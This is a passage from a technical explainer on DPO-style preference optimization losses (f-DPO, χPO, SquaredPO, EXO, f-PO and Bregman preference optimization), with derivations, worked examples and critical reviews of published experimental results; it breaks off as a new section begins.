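Replacing the KL penalty changes DPO's score and generally gives the chosen and rejected responses weights of unequal size. Changing only the loss shape keeps the score the same, so the weights stay equal and opposite. *Beyond Reverse KL* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) identifies which penalties still lead to a supervised loss on preference pairs and calls the resulting family f-DPO.

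### From a penalty to a score

An f-divergence compares two distributions through their probability ratio. With $u(y) = \pi(y|x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)$, it is

$$D_\phi(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[\phi(u(y))\big]$$

where the generator $\phi$ is a convex function with $\phi(1) = 0$. (Most papers write the generator as $f$, hence the name, but $f$ already stands for the loss shape.) The average of $u$ under the reference is always 1, so by Jensen's inequality the divergence cannot be negative. The generator $u\log u$ gives the KL divergence used in RLHF. Papers on this topic call it the reverse KL, to distinguish it from the forward KL, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\|\pi)$, whose generator is $-\log u$.

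The new objective is to maximize $\mathbb{E}_\pi[r] - \beta D_\phi(\pi\|\pi_{\text{ref}})$. The policy's probabilities must sum to 1, and none can be negative. Each constraint gets a Lagrange multiplier: $\lambda(x)$ for the sum and $\kappa(y) \ge 0$ for each response. Setting the derivative with respect to $\pi(y|x)$ to zero gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta\,\phi'(u(y)) + \lambda(x) - \kappa(y)$$

The multiplier $\kappa(y)$ can be positive only if the optimal policy gives $y$ zero probability. If every response keeps some probability, all these multipliers are zero, and the reward equals $\beta\phi'(u)$ plus a constant for the prompt. As in DPO, the constant cancels when the Bradley–Terry model subtracts one reward from the other:

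$$\mathcal{L}_{f\text{-DPO}} = -\log\sigma\big(\beta\phi'(u_w) - \beta\phi'(u_l)\big)$$

For the reverse KL, $\phi'(u) = \log u + 1$, and the loss is DPO's.

Wang and colleagues reach this result indirectly. They first copy the form of DPO's solution, in which a factor $Z(x)$ rescales the probabilities, and obtain $r = \beta\phi'(uZ)$. If $\phi'$ is a logarithm, $Z$ becomes a separate term, but with other functions it stays inside $\phi'$. That formula generally doesn't give the optimum for other divergences. The correct solution subtracts a constant from the reward before applying the inverse of $\phi'$, instead of rescaling the probabilities afterwards.

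### Penalties that allow zero probability

The derivation requires $\phi'$ to be invertible and undefined at $u = 0$. For the divergences that meet these conditions, $\phi'$ falls to minus infinity as $u$ approaches zero. The marginal penalty for lowering a response's probability therefore grows without bound as that probability nears zero and eventually outweighs any finite gain in reward, so the optimal policy gives every response a nonzero probability.

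The chi-squared divergence fails this test. With $\phi(u) = \frac{1}{2}(u-1)^2$, the derivative is $u - 1$, which is only −1 at zero. Suppose the reference gives each of two responses probability 1/2, their rewards differ by 1, and $\beta = 0.25$. The formula requires the two ratios to differ by 4, but they must add up to 2. The actual optimum has ratios of 2 and 0 for any reward difference of at least 0.5, so the policy no longer determines the reward. With the f-DPO loss, the predicted preference could never exceed $\sigma(0.5)$, or 62%, although a reward difference of 1 implies 73%.

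Total variation, another common f-divergence, fails because its $\phi'$ takes only two values and has no inverse.

Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026) later showed in *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* that the generator need not be convex. For a smooth generator whose slope has a limit at zero, the f-DPO loss follows from the objective exactly when that limit is minus infinity.

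### Very probable and very improbable responses

The example pair has log-ratios of 2 and −1, so $u_w = e^2 \approx 7.39$ and $u_l = e^{-1} \approx 0.37$. The table gives each score, up to a constant, and the difference between the two responses' scores. By the chain rule, the gradient of the score is $u\phi''(u)\nabla\log\pi$, so $u\phi''(u)$ multiplies each response's usual weight. The last two columns give this factor for the example.

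| Penalty | Score $\phi'(u)$ | Score difference | Weight factor | Chosen | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL | $\log u$ | 3.00 | $1$ | 1 | 1 |
| Forward KL | $-1/u$ | 2.58 | $1/u$ | 0.14 | 2.72 |
| Jensen–Shannon | $\log\frac{2u}{1+u}$ | 1.19 | $1/(1+u)$ | 0.12 | 0.73 |
| α-divergence, $\alpha = 0.5$ | $(1-u^{-\alpha})/\alpha$ | 2.56 | $u^{-\alpha}$ | 0.37 | 1.65 |
| Chi-squared | $u - 1$ | 7.02 | $u$ | 7.39 | 0.37 |
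| Chi-squared plus KL | $u + \log u$ | 10.02 | $1+u$ | 8.39 | 1.37 |

The α-divergences run from the reverse KL at $\alpha = 0$ to the forward KL at $\alpha = 1$. Wang and colleagues define the chi-squared divergence without the factor of one half, which doubles its score difference to 14.04 unless $\beta$ is also halved.

For very probable responses, the forward KL, Jensen–Shannon and α scores level off, so making a favoured response still more probable gains little. The chi-squared score grows in proportion to $u$, far faster than the logarithm. For very improbable responses, the forward KL score falls most steeply, reaching −100 at $u = 0.01$, where the log-ratio is −4.6. The Jensen–Shannon score falls at about the same rate as the log-ratio, and the chi-squared score never falls below −1.

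In the example, the forward KL gives the rejected response 20 times the weight of the chosen one, and chi-squared does the reverse. The choice of divergence therefore affects the direction of the update even for a single pair, unlike the shape of the loss.

Near the reference policy, the penalties differ only in strength. At $u = 1$ the weight factor is 1/2 for Jensen–Shannon, 2 for chi-squared plus KL, and 1 for the rest. Training therefore starts out like DPO with half the $\beta$ under the Jensen–Shannon penalty, and like DPO with twice the $\beta$ under the chi-squared plus KL penalty. An experiment that uses the same $\beta$ for every divergence is therefore partly comparing regularization strengths.

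The optimal policies differ much more. The forward KL keeps inferior responses from disappearing. With $\beta = 0.1$ and two responses that are equally likely under the reference policy but have rewards 1 apart, the worse response keeps a probability of 4.8% under the forward KL and 0.005% under the reverse KL. Adding chi-squared to the KL penalty stops rare responses from becoming dominant. With the same $\beta$, if a single response has a reference probability of 0.1% and a reward 1 higher than all others, its probability rises to only 0.9% under chi-squared plus KL, compared with 96% under the reverse KL and 90% under the forward KL.

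### Diversity in the f-DPO experiments

The usual argument for changing the divergence is that the reverse KL is "mode-seeking", concentrating probability on a few responses, while the forward KL is "mode-covering". *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) still presents f-DPO as a trade-off between the two. The terms describe what happens when a simple model, such as a single bell curve, has to fit a distribution with several peaks, and they apply only loosely to a flexible policy with a reward. Whenever $\phi'$ is invertible, as it is for the reverse KL, two responses with equal rewards have the same $u$ at the optimum, so they keep their relative proportions from the reference. The penalties differ in how much probability they leave to responses with lower rewards.

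Wang and colleagues first trained GPT-2-large to continue film reviews from IMDb, with a sentiment classifier as the reward. They compared f-DPO at $\beta = 0.1$ with PPO at four penalty strengths from 0.01 to 0.3. Although PPO trained directly on the classifier's scores, f-DPO achieved a higher reward at a given divergence from the reference. As the argument predicts, the reverse KL produced the lowest entropy and the forward KL the highest, with Jensen–Shannon and the α-divergences between them. PPO became unstable when the reward included a forward KL or Jensen–Shannon penalty, because these penalties fluctuate more from sample to sample.

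They then trained Pythia 2.8B, an open language model, on Anthropic's HH dataset of helpful and harmless dialogues. They measured accuracy as the share of test pairs the model ranked correctly. To measure diversity, they sampled 25 responses to each prompt. A lower self-BLEU means less overlap between the responses, and a higher distinct-2 means fewer repeated two-word sequences.

| Penalty | Accuracy | Entropy | Self-BLEU | Distinct-2 |
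|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL | 67.19% | 12.25 | 0.880 | 0.151 |
| Jensen–Shannon | 66.80% | 12.31 | 0.878 | 0.159 |
| $\alpha = 0.3$ | 59.77% | 12.85 | 0.849 | 0.199 |
| $\alpha = 0.5$ | 61.72% | 12.90 | 0.841 | 0.206 |
| $\alpha = 0.7$ | 57.42% | 12.98 | 0.839 | 0.202 |
| Forward KL | 54.30% | 13.01 | 0.834 | 0.210 |

Diversity rises down the table, but accuracy falls almost to chance. Every accuracy is a multiple of 1/256, which suggests a test set of 256 pairs and a standard error of about 3 percentage points. If so, the reverse KL and Jensen–Shannon models differ by one pair, and the forward KL model's 139 correct answers could easily be luck. A model that learned little from the preferences would also stay about as diverse as it was before training. Because the table has no row for the starting model, we can't tell whether the more diverse models kept their diversity while learning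 the preferences or were just weakly trained.

Changing the sampling temperature had a much larger effect on diversity. Raising it from 1.0 to 1.4 increased distinct-2 for the reverse KL model from 0.151 to 0.657. At 1.4, the Jensen–Shannon model was slightly less diverse by this measure, at 0.644. High temperatures can make text worse, so a fair test would compare quality at equal diversity. GPT-4 did prefer the Jensen–Shannon model's answers to those of the reverse KL model on MT-Bench, a set of open-ended conversations.

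Wang and colleagues also studied calibration, the match between a model's confidence and how often it is right. They prove that two policies' expected calibration errors differ by at most $2\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}}$, averaged over prompts. A calibration error cannot exceed 1, and the bound passes 1 on any prompt where the KL is above 0.125. The KLs that Song and colleagues measured after DPO training were hundreds of times larger, so the theorem does not usefully limit the calibration error of such models. In Wang and colleagues' experiments on HH, with $\beta$ at 0.1, 0.3 and 0.9, calibration error grew during training and grew less when $\beta$ was larger. This fits the idea that a policy closer to its reference stays better calibrated, but the bound is too loose to explain the result.

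Later work also finds a trade-off between win rate and diversity within f-DPO, but suggests that it is avoidable. *Preference Optimization by Estimating the Ratio of the Data Distribution* (Kim, Bae et al., 2025) reports that f-DPO's variants gained diversity but lost win rate on Pythia 2.8B. The paper's own losses, which apply a Bregman divergence to preference ratios, improved both compared with DPO. The paper also correctly marks f-DPO as failing to preserve DPO's optimal policy, although changing the penalty is meant to change that policy.

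The best evidence for mode-covering penalties on larger models comes from online reinforcement learning. *The Choice of Divergence* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) trained Llama and Qwen models with 7 to 32 billion parameters on mathematics and database queries, where a program can check the answer. Such training often makes a model more likely to succeed on one attempt but less likely to succeed at least once in many attempts. Models trained with a reverse KL penalty, or with none, could solve only about 85% of the problems they had solved before. Models trained with forward KL or Jensen–Shannon penalties performed better than those trained with GRPO on both single and multiple attempts.

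However, besides changing the divergence, the method sorts the prompts before training by how often the starting model solves them. It applies only the penalty to prompts that the model nearly always solves, and only the reward to harder ones. With the forward KL, the penalty amounts to supervised training on the starting model's own correct answers. The paper calls this a rehearsal mechanism, and rehearsal may account for much of the benefit. An offline preference loss such as f-DPO has no equivalent, since the policy trains only on the stored pairs.

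### Chi-squared preference optimization

Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, chose a divergence to prevent over-optimization, which they trace to errors in the learned reward. A reward fitted to samples from the reference policy is accurate on average for those samples. The question is how accurate it remains for the responses of a new policy. If $\Delta$ is the error in the reward difference between a response and a random reference response, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

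$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}|\Delta| = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[u\,|\Delta|\big] \le \sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[u^2]}\,\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[\Delta^2]}$$

Let $u = \pi/\pi_{\text{ref}}$. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the policy's expected reward error is at most $\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[u^2]}$ times the root-mean-square error on the reference's own samples. The first factor depends only on how far the policy has moved from the reference, and $\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[u^2]$ equals 1 plus twice the chi-squared divergence. A chi-squared penalty is therefore largest for the policies whose rewards are least certain. Reinforcement learning researchers call this pessimism. The KL divergence gives no such bound, since it can stay small while $u$ is very large on a few rare responses.

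Chi-squared alone would let the optimal policy give some responses zero probability. Huang and colleagues therefore add the KL divergence, which makes the generator $\frac{1}{2}(u-1)^2 + u\log u$ and the score $u + \log u$. Their method, χPO, changes one line of DPO's code and also limits the size of the scaled margin. They need the KL term only to keep probabilities positive, and their guarantee holds for any KL weight above 0 and up to 1.

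The guarantee concerns how much reward χPO's policy loses against any other policy $\pi^*$ chosen for comparison. It assumes that judges follow the Bradley–Terry model, that the responses in the data come from the reference, and that rewards lie between 0 and $R$. The set of policies $\Pi$ must contain the optimum of the regularized objective, and every scaled margin must lie within $\pm V$. With $n$ preference pairs and a suitable $\beta$, the loss in reward is, with probability at least $1-\delta$, at most of the order of

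$$V e^{2R}\sqrt{\frac{C(\pi^*)\,\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}}, \qquad C(\pi^*) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi^*}\left[\frac{\pi^*(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)}\right]$$

The coefficient $C(\pi^*)$ measures how well the data cover $\pi^*$, and equals 2 for a policy that keeps only the better half of the reference's responses. χPO thus competes with every well-covered policy, while DPO's guarantee depends on the worst-covered policy in the set. The bound is loose in practice, since $e^{2R}$ is about 22,000 when $R = 5$. The best $\beta$ also depends on $C(\pi^*)$, which is unknown. The bound also assumes a single true reward. Huang and colleagues prove that no algorithm can achieve a guarantee of this kind for general preferences, which may form cycles.

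An example with four responses illustrates the difference. The reference gives $a_0$ probability 1/2, $a_1$ and $a_2$ probability $1/(2n)$ each, and $a_3$ the rest. The true rewards are 1/2 for $a_0$, 1 for $a_1$, and 0 for the other two. With $n$ pairs, there is a fair chance that neither $a_1$ nor $a_2$ appears in the data. Training may then settle on a reward that mixes up $a_1$ and $a_2$ but is still consistent with the data.

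For $n = 10$ and $\beta = 0.1$, DPO's optimal policy under this wrong reward produces the worthless $a_2$ 94% of the time. Its average true reward is 0.03, compared with 0.30 for the reference. χPO produces $a_2$ 26% of the time and the safe $a_0$ 72% of the time, for an average of 0.36. Increasing $\beta$ to 0.5 raises DPO's average to 0.33, but the gap between DPO and χPO widens with $n$, because DPO needs a large $\beta$ to avoid the error, which keeps it too close to the reference. At $\beta = 0.1$, DPO also lowers the probability of $a_0$, a response in the data, from 50% to 6%.

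### Tests of χPO

Huang and colleagues trained a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model to summarize Reddit posts and used GPT-4o to judge the summaries. The table gives win rates against a fixed baseline.

| $\beta$ | Passes through the data | χPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1% | 50.3% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8% | 3.4% |
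| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

DPO and χPO performed about equally at the usual setting of one pass with $\beta = 0.05$, but DPO deteriorated much faster with longer training or a smaller $\beta$. Part of the gap at equal $\beta$ could come from χPO's penalty being twice as strong near the reference. But after four passes, χPO with $\beta = 0.005$ also beat DPO with $\beta = 0.05$, by 51.6% to 38.0%, even though its penalty near the reference was only one-fifth as strong, so the shape of the penalty must matter too.

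### Private and corrupted labels

*Square χPO* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2025) keeps χPO's score but replaces the logistic loss with the squared error between the predicted probability and the label. For a pair with the chosen response first, the squared error is $(1-\sigma(v))^2$. This is the Savage loss from Tang and colleagues' list, and it limits the influence of wrong labels.

The method also handles labels randomized to protect the judges' privacy. In the standard scheme, each label flips with probability $1/(1+e^{\varepsilon})$, where a smaller $\varepsilon$ means more privacy. With $\varepsilon = 1$, 27% of labels flip. Square χPO codes the two labels as +1 and −1 and multiplies them by $(e^\varepsilon+1)/(e^\varepsilon-1)$, or 2.16 in this case, so that the average of the noisy labels matches that of the true labels.

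The paper is theoretical and proves that when labels are flipped at random, the error shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$ and still depends on the coverage of a single comparison policy. It also gives a guarantee when an adversary controls a fraction of the labels. Tampering does more harm after the privacy step than before it, because the rescaling then magnifies the tampered labels as well. A second version protects the prompts and responses as well as the labels.

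### A non-convex penalty and falling probabilities

Pipano and colleagues used their weaker condition to design SquaredPO, which has the non-convex generator $\frac{1}{2}(\log u)^2$ and the score $(\log u)/u$. They wanted to prevent displacement, DPO's tendency to lower the probabilities of both chosen and rejected responses.

Pipano and colleagues start from the fact that the f-DPO loss also follows from a different objective, whose penalty covers only the responses in the dataset. If some response outside the dataset has a higher reward than those in it, the optimal policy for that objective gives each response in the dataset at most $c$ times its reference probability, where $c \le 1$ is the point at which the generator is lowest. For $u\log u$, $c$ is 0.37, and for χPO's generator it is 0.57. They therefore recommend generators that are lowest at 1 or above, such as SquaredPO's.

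This condition does not really distinguish between losses, because adding a multiple of $u - 1$ to a generator moves its minimum without changing the divergence or the f-DPO loss. For example, the generator $u\log u - u + 1$ has its minimum at $u = 1$ and yields the ordinary DPO loss.

The score itself better explains how SquaredPO behaves. At a log-ratio of −5, the score is about −742. With $\beta = 0.01$, a rejected response at that log-ratio and a chosen one at its reference probability give a scaled margin of 7.4, so the loss is almost zero and the updates nearly stop. DPO would need a log-ratio of −742 to reach the same margin. The score peaks at $u = e$, and beyond that point training lowers the probability of a chosen response and raises that of a rejected one.

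Pipano and colleagues used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights, to train Llama-3-8B-Instruct on Reddit summaries with $\beta = 0.01$. Of the chosen responses that became less probable during the first pass under DPO, 99.6% became even less probable in each of the next three passes. Under SquaredPO, the figure was 4.2%. The table gives win rates against the starting model, as judged by GPT-4.

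| Passes through the data | SquaredPO | χPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.8% | 51.2% | 51.8% |
| 2 | 50.6% | 48.9% | 45.0% |
| 4 | 51.0% | 48.3% | 34.7% |

DPO again declined the most, which supports the earlier results for χPO on a larger model. But no method beat the starting model by even two points, so the table mainly shows how well each method avoids damage and provides very little evidence of how well it learns. After one pass, the three methods also had nearly equal length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2, between 29.2% and 29.6%. All three used a $\beta$ that is small for DPO, and a larger value might have prevented much of DPO's decline.

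## Losses that match a target distribution

Changing the divergence in the penalty, as f-DPO does, changes which policy is optimal. A loss can also keep the optimal policy fixed as a target and use a divergence to measure how far the trained policy is from it. The target is usually DPO's closed-form solution $\pi^*$, the reference policy reweighted by $e^{r/\beta}$.

Shortly before DPO appeared, Go, Korbak and colleagues (2023), in *Aligning Language Models with Preferences through f-divergence Minimization*, separated the choice of target distribution from the choice of divergence. An f-divergence is zero only when the policy equals the target, so if the policy can represent the target, every f-divergence has the same optimum. If it cannot, each divergence may favour a different approximation. They compared four divergences on thirteen tasks, such as reducing gender bias and generating code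 that compiles, and none was best on every task. On many targets, training with the Jensen–Shannon divergence brought the model closer to the target than training with the forward KL, even when closeness was measured by the forward KL. So the result depends on both where a divergence has its optimum and how easily gradient descent can reduce it.

### Forward and reverse KL to the target

RLHF minimizes the reverse KL to the target, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi^*)$, as the proof of the closed-form solution implies. Ji, Lu and colleagues (2024) argue in *Towards Efficient Exact Optimization of Language Model Alignment* that DPO minimizes the forward KL, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\|\pi)$. Both methods penalize drift from the reference with the reverse KL, but they fit the resulting target differently.

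A toy example shows why this could matter. Suppose the target policy answers "New York" or "Los Angeles" 49% of the time each, and "New Angeles" or "Los York" 1% each. The trained policy is too simple to match this distribution, because it picks the two words independently.

| | New York | Los Angeles | Nonsense names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 49% | 49% | 2% |
| Best fit by forward KL | 25% | 25% | 50% |
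| Best fit by reverse KL | 95% | 0.1% | 5% |

The forward KL heavily penalizes missing a likely answer, so the policy covers both cities and produces nonsense half the time. The reverse KL penalizes producing unlikely answers, so the policy settles on one city, and either would do equally well. Ji and colleagues call the first behaviour mean-seeking and the second mode-seeking, and prefer mode-seeking for generating text.

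Efficient exact optimization (EXO) draws $K$ responses from the reference policy. It turns the policy's log-ratios into one probability distribution over these responses and the rewards into another, then minimizes the reverse KL between the two. As $K$ grows, the direction of its updates approaches that of reinforcement learning.

But preference datasets usually contain only two responses per prompt, and the advantage can disappear in that case. In the toy example, suppose the reference policy gives all four names equal probability and $\beta = 1$. With pairs drawn from the reference, DPO and the two-response version of EXO have the same minimum, at which half the output is nonsense. Every pair in which New York is preferred to a nonsense name has a counterpart in which Los Angeles is, and the two push the policy in opposite directions. A divergence that is mode-seeking over whole distributions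 may not be mode-seeking when it is computed on pairs.

### f-PO

Han, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *f-PO*, extend EXO from the reverse KL to any f-divergence. For a preference pair, the policy's implicit reward gives the chosen response a probability of $\sigma(v)$ and the rejected one $\sigma(-v)$. In the example pair from the first section, these are 57% and 43%. The target comes from the label. Ideally it would be 100% and 0%, but some divergences are then infinite, so f-PO uses $1-\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon$, with $\varepsilon = 0.001$ in the smaller experiments. With generator $\phi$, the loss is

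$$(1-\varepsilon)\,\phi\!\left(\frac{\sigma(v)}{1-\varepsilon}\right) + \varepsilon\,\phi\!\left(\frac{\sigma(-v)}{\varepsilon}\right)$$

For the forward KL, $\phi(u) = -\log u$, and the loss becomes

$$-(1-\varepsilon)\log\sigma(v) - \varepsilon\log\sigma(-v)$$

plus a constant. This is conservative DPO, and it turns into ordinary DPO as $\varepsilon$ goes to zero. For the reverse KL, $\phi(u) = u\log u$, and the loss is EXO's:

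$$\sigma(v)\log\frac{\sigma(v)}{1-\varepsilon} + \sigma(-v)\log\frac{\sigma(-v)}{\varepsilon}$$

(The *f-PO* paper swaps the names of the two KL divergences because it lists the policy first.) An α-divergence connects the two losses, with EXO at $\alpha = 0$ and DPO at $\alpha = 1$.

All these losses depend only on the scaled margin. For pairwise data, f-PO is therefore another way to choose the shape of the loss, and its updates for a single pair lie along the same line as DPO's.

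If a reward model supplies the true preference probability for each pair, every $\phi$ has its minimum where $\sigma(v)$ equals that probability. With recorded labels this is no longer so, as Kim and colleagues point out. EXO makes a clear example. If a share $q$ of judges prefer one response, its expected loss is lowest at

$$v = (2q-1)\log\frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}$$

With $q = 0.75$ and $\varepsilon = 0.001$, the learned reward difference is 3.45, compared with 1.10 for DPO. Raising $\varepsilon$ to 0.01 reduces the difference to 2.30, so $\varepsilon$, which Han and colleagues introduce to avoid numerical problems, also sets the strength of the learned preferences. The difference is proportional to $2q-1$, as it is with the squared loss.

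### What the f-PO experiments show

Han and colleagues fine-tuned Pythia 2.8B on Reddit summaries (TL;DR) and on dialogues from the HH dataset. They used GPT-4 to compare the outputs with those of the supervised starting model and with the chosen responses in the data. The f-PO rows use an α-divergence with $\alpha = 0.1$, the best-performing value in a sweep on HH.

| Training signal | Method | TL;DR, vs start | TL;DR, vs chosen | HH, vs start | HH, vs chosen |
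|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preference pairs | DPO | 57.0% | 30.5% | 58.0% | 37.0% |
| Preference pairs | EXO | 83.0% | 55.0% | 73.0% | 51.0% |
| Preference pairs | f-PO | 84.0% | 61.5% | 80.5% | 56.0% |
| Reward model | PPO | 77.0% | 52.0% | 66.5% | 52.0% |
| Reward model | DPO | 70.0% | 41.0% | 75.5% | 49.0% |
| Reward model | EXO | 84.5% | 64.0% | 83.5% | 60.0% |
| Reward model | f-PO | 87.5% | 60.0% | 85.0% | 63.5% |

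Each figure is based on 100 prompts, so its standard error is up to 5 percentage points. Most of the gaps between f-PO and EXO are too small to interpret. The gap between f-PO and DPO is far larger, but much of it may come from a weak baseline, since the DPO numbers are from the EXO paper. When Kim and colleagues retrained all three methods on HH with the same base model and shared settings, DPO won 48.5% of comparisons with the chosen responses, EXO 49.5% and f-PO 52.0%, which reduced f-PO's lead over DPO from 19 points to 3.5.

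Han and colleagues also trained 7- and 8-billion-parameter models, this time with SimPO's score in place of DPO's. On AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled win rates were 0.6 to 2.2 points higher than SimPO's, reaching 45.3% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. On Arena-Hard, the Llama base model improved from 23.4% to 28.2%.

The gains are hard to credit to the divergence. In three of the four configurations $\alpha$ was 0.99, which makes the loss nearly the same as the logistic loss that SimPO already uses. Without label smoothing, the gradient weight at $\alpha = 0.99$ is $\sigma(v)^{0.01}\sigma(-v)/0.99$, which stays within about 2% of the logistic weight for $v$ between −3 and 3. Han and colleagues tuned their own margin and learning rate but copied the SimPO results from the SimPO paper, so tuning is a more plausible source of the gains.

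### Matching a ratio

Kim and colleagues' Bregman preference optimization (BPO) generalizes DPO while keeping its optimal policy, even with recorded labels. It builds on the fact that the ratios between a policy's probabilities determine the policy. For DPO's optimal policy, the earlier formula gives these ratios using only the reference policy and the judges' preference probabilities.

Let $q$ be the probability that judges prefer $y_w$ to $y_l$. BPO compares two ratios:

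$$R_{\text{data}} = \frac{1-q}{q}, \qquad R = \left[\frac{\pi(y_l|x)\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w|x)}{\pi(y_w|x)\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l|x)}\right]^{\beta} = e^{-v}$$

It measures the gap between them with a Bregman divergence. For a strictly convex function $h$, this is the distance at $R_{\text{data}}$ between $h$ and its tangent drawn at $R$:

$$h(R_{\text{data}}) - h(R) - h'(R)\,(R_{\text{data}} - R)$$

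The difficulty is that a dataset contains single judgments, not $q$. But $R_{\text{data}}$ meets the policy only in the product $h'(R)R_{\text{data}}$. Averaging this product over pairs in their recorded order gives the same result as averaging $h'(R)$ over pairs in the reverse order, because multiplying by $(1-q)/q$ converts one frequency into the other. Reversing a pair turns $R$ into $1/R$. The unknown ratio therefore disappears, leaving

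$$\mathcal{L}_h = h'(R)\,R - h(R) - h'(1/R)$$

DPO corresponds to $h(R) = \frac{1}{2}[R\log R - (1+R)\log(1+R)]$. With this choice, $h'(R)R - h(R)$ and $-h'(1/R)$ both simplify to $\frac{1}{2}\log(1+R)$. Their sum is $\log(1+R) = \log(1+e^{-v})$, the DPO loss. In the example pair, $R = e^{-0.3} = 0.741$, and the loss is again 0.554.

According to BPO's optimality theorem, the loss has the same minimizer as DPO's for every valid $h$. The Bregman divergence is zero only when the two ratios are equal, and if they are equal for all pairs, the policy must be DPO's optimal policy.

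Gradient weights give another way to see this. If $w(v)$ is the weight at scaled margin $v$, training on a pair with mixed judgments settles where $q\,w(v) = (1-q)\,w(-v)$. Differentiating $\mathcal{L}_h$ gives

$$w(v) = R^2h''(R) + \frac{h''(1/R)}{R}, \qquad \frac{w(v)}{w(-v)} = R = e^{-v}$$

The balance point is therefore $v = \log\frac{q}{1-q}$ whatever $h$ is. In the GPO family, the Savage loss has the same balance point, and it is the BPO loss for $h(R) = \frac{1}{2(1+R)}$ up to a constant. The exponential loss also has this balance point if $v$ is replaced by $v/2$. The squared and hinge losses do not have it, and neither does EXO.

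### Where the choice of h matters

The theorem assumes that judges are never unanimous, that the data cover every pair, and that the policy can match every ratio. When these assumptions fail, losses with the same ideal optimum can behave very differently.

Kim and colleagues mainly study a family with a parameter $\lambda$, scaled to match DPO's gradient at the start of training. They call it scaled Basu's power divergence (SBA). Its weight is

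$$w(v) = \tfrac{1}{4}\big(e^{-(1+\lambda)v} + e^{\lambda v}\big)$$

At $\lambda = -0.5$, this is the exponential loss with $v$ halved. At $\lambda = 0$ and $\lambda = 1$, it gives rescaled versions of two older methods for estimating ratios, KLIEP and LSIF. The table shows each loss's weight relative to its weight at $v = 0$, with $\varepsilon = 0.001$ for EXO and f-PO.

| Loss | $v=-3$ | $v=0$ | $v=3$ | Learned difference for $q=0.75$ |
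|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 1.9 | 1 | 0.09 | 1.10 |
| EXO | 0.26 | 1 | 0.10 | 3.45 |
| f-PO, $\alpha = 0.1$ | 0.29 | 1 | 0.11 | 3.35 |
| SBA, $\lambda = -0.5$ | 4.5 | 1 | 0.22 | 1.10 |
| SBA, $\lambda = 0$ | 10.5 | 1 | 0.52 | 1.10 |
| SBA, $\lambda = 1.2$ | 368 | 1 | 18.3 | 1.10 |

With one judgment per pair, no BPO loss reaches its minimum at a finite margin, but DPO's weight shrinks as the margin grows. With $\lambda$ above zero, the weight eventually grows exponentially, so training pushes a pair apart more strongly as the policy separates it better. Kim and colleagues found that gradients became very large when $R$ was small, and kept $R$ from falling below 0.01 in the loss. In a standard implementation, this clipping stops the updates once $v$ passes 4.6, a stopping point that the theorem does not cover.

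Wrong labels also affect these losses differently. In the earlier batch of 32 pairs, the mislabeled pair would receive about 1% of the total weight under EXO and 92% under SBA with $\lambda = 1.2$, compared with 7.5% under the logistic loss.

Even with complete data and an unrestricted policy, the choice of $h$ can change the optimum when preferences violate the Bradley–Terry model. In the earlier example of transitive preferences that no reward can reproduce, judges prefer $y_1$ to $y_2$, $y_2$ to $y_3$, and $y_1$ to $y_3$, each 75% of the time. The optimal scaled margin between neighbouring responses is 0.76 under DPO, 0.71 for $\lambda = 0$, and 0.64 for $\lambda = 1.2$. With a uniform reference and $\beta = 0.1$, the policy then prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ by about 1,900 to 1 under DPO and 580 to 1 under SBA with $\lambda = 1.2$.

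### Tests of BPO

In the HH experiment with Pythia 2.8B, SBA with $\lambda = 1.2$ won 57.0% of comparisons with the chosen responses, against 48.5% for DPO. It also kept more diversity, with an entropy of 3.01 against DPO's 2.80 (the starting model had 3.51). The best f-PO variant won 54.5%, but its entropy fell to 2.53.

These win rates again come from 100 prompts, and 57.0% is the highest result from eight values of $\lambda$; the lowest was 46.0%. At $\lambda = 0$, SBA won 53.5% and the unscaled version of the same loss won 48.5%. The two losses differ only by a constant factor of 4, which the optimizer, RMSprop, largely removes, as Adam does, so this 5-point gap suggests how much of the range across $\lambda$ could be noise. However, the unscaled version failed to train at $\lambda = 1.2$ and above, so very large gradients did cause trouble.

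For summaries written by GPT-J, an older 6-billion-parameter model, BPO won 61.0% of comparisons against the chosen summaries and DPO won 47.0%. This larger gap came with $\lambda = -0.5$, which had a win rate of only 48.0% on dialogue. The clipping was also tighter, stopping updates at a scaled margin of about 3.7, which may itself have raised BPO's win rate.

For the benchmark runs with larger models, Kim and colleagues also used $\lambda = -0.5$ and mixed the SBA loss with the logistic one. Applied to SimPO's score on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, BPO raised the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 53.7% to 55.9% and the raw win rate from 47.5% to 51.5%, with a standard deviation of 1.5 points. The gain on Arena-Hard, from 36.5% to 38.0%, lies within the confidence interval. As with f-PO, the runs on larger models used a different setting from the one that stood out on a small dialogue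 model.

### A prior that can be anything

Tutunov, Grosnit and Bou-Ammar (2025), in *Many of Your DPOs are Secretly One*, take the opposite approach. They keep DPO's logistic loss and replace the reference policy with a freely chosen prior $\zeta$:

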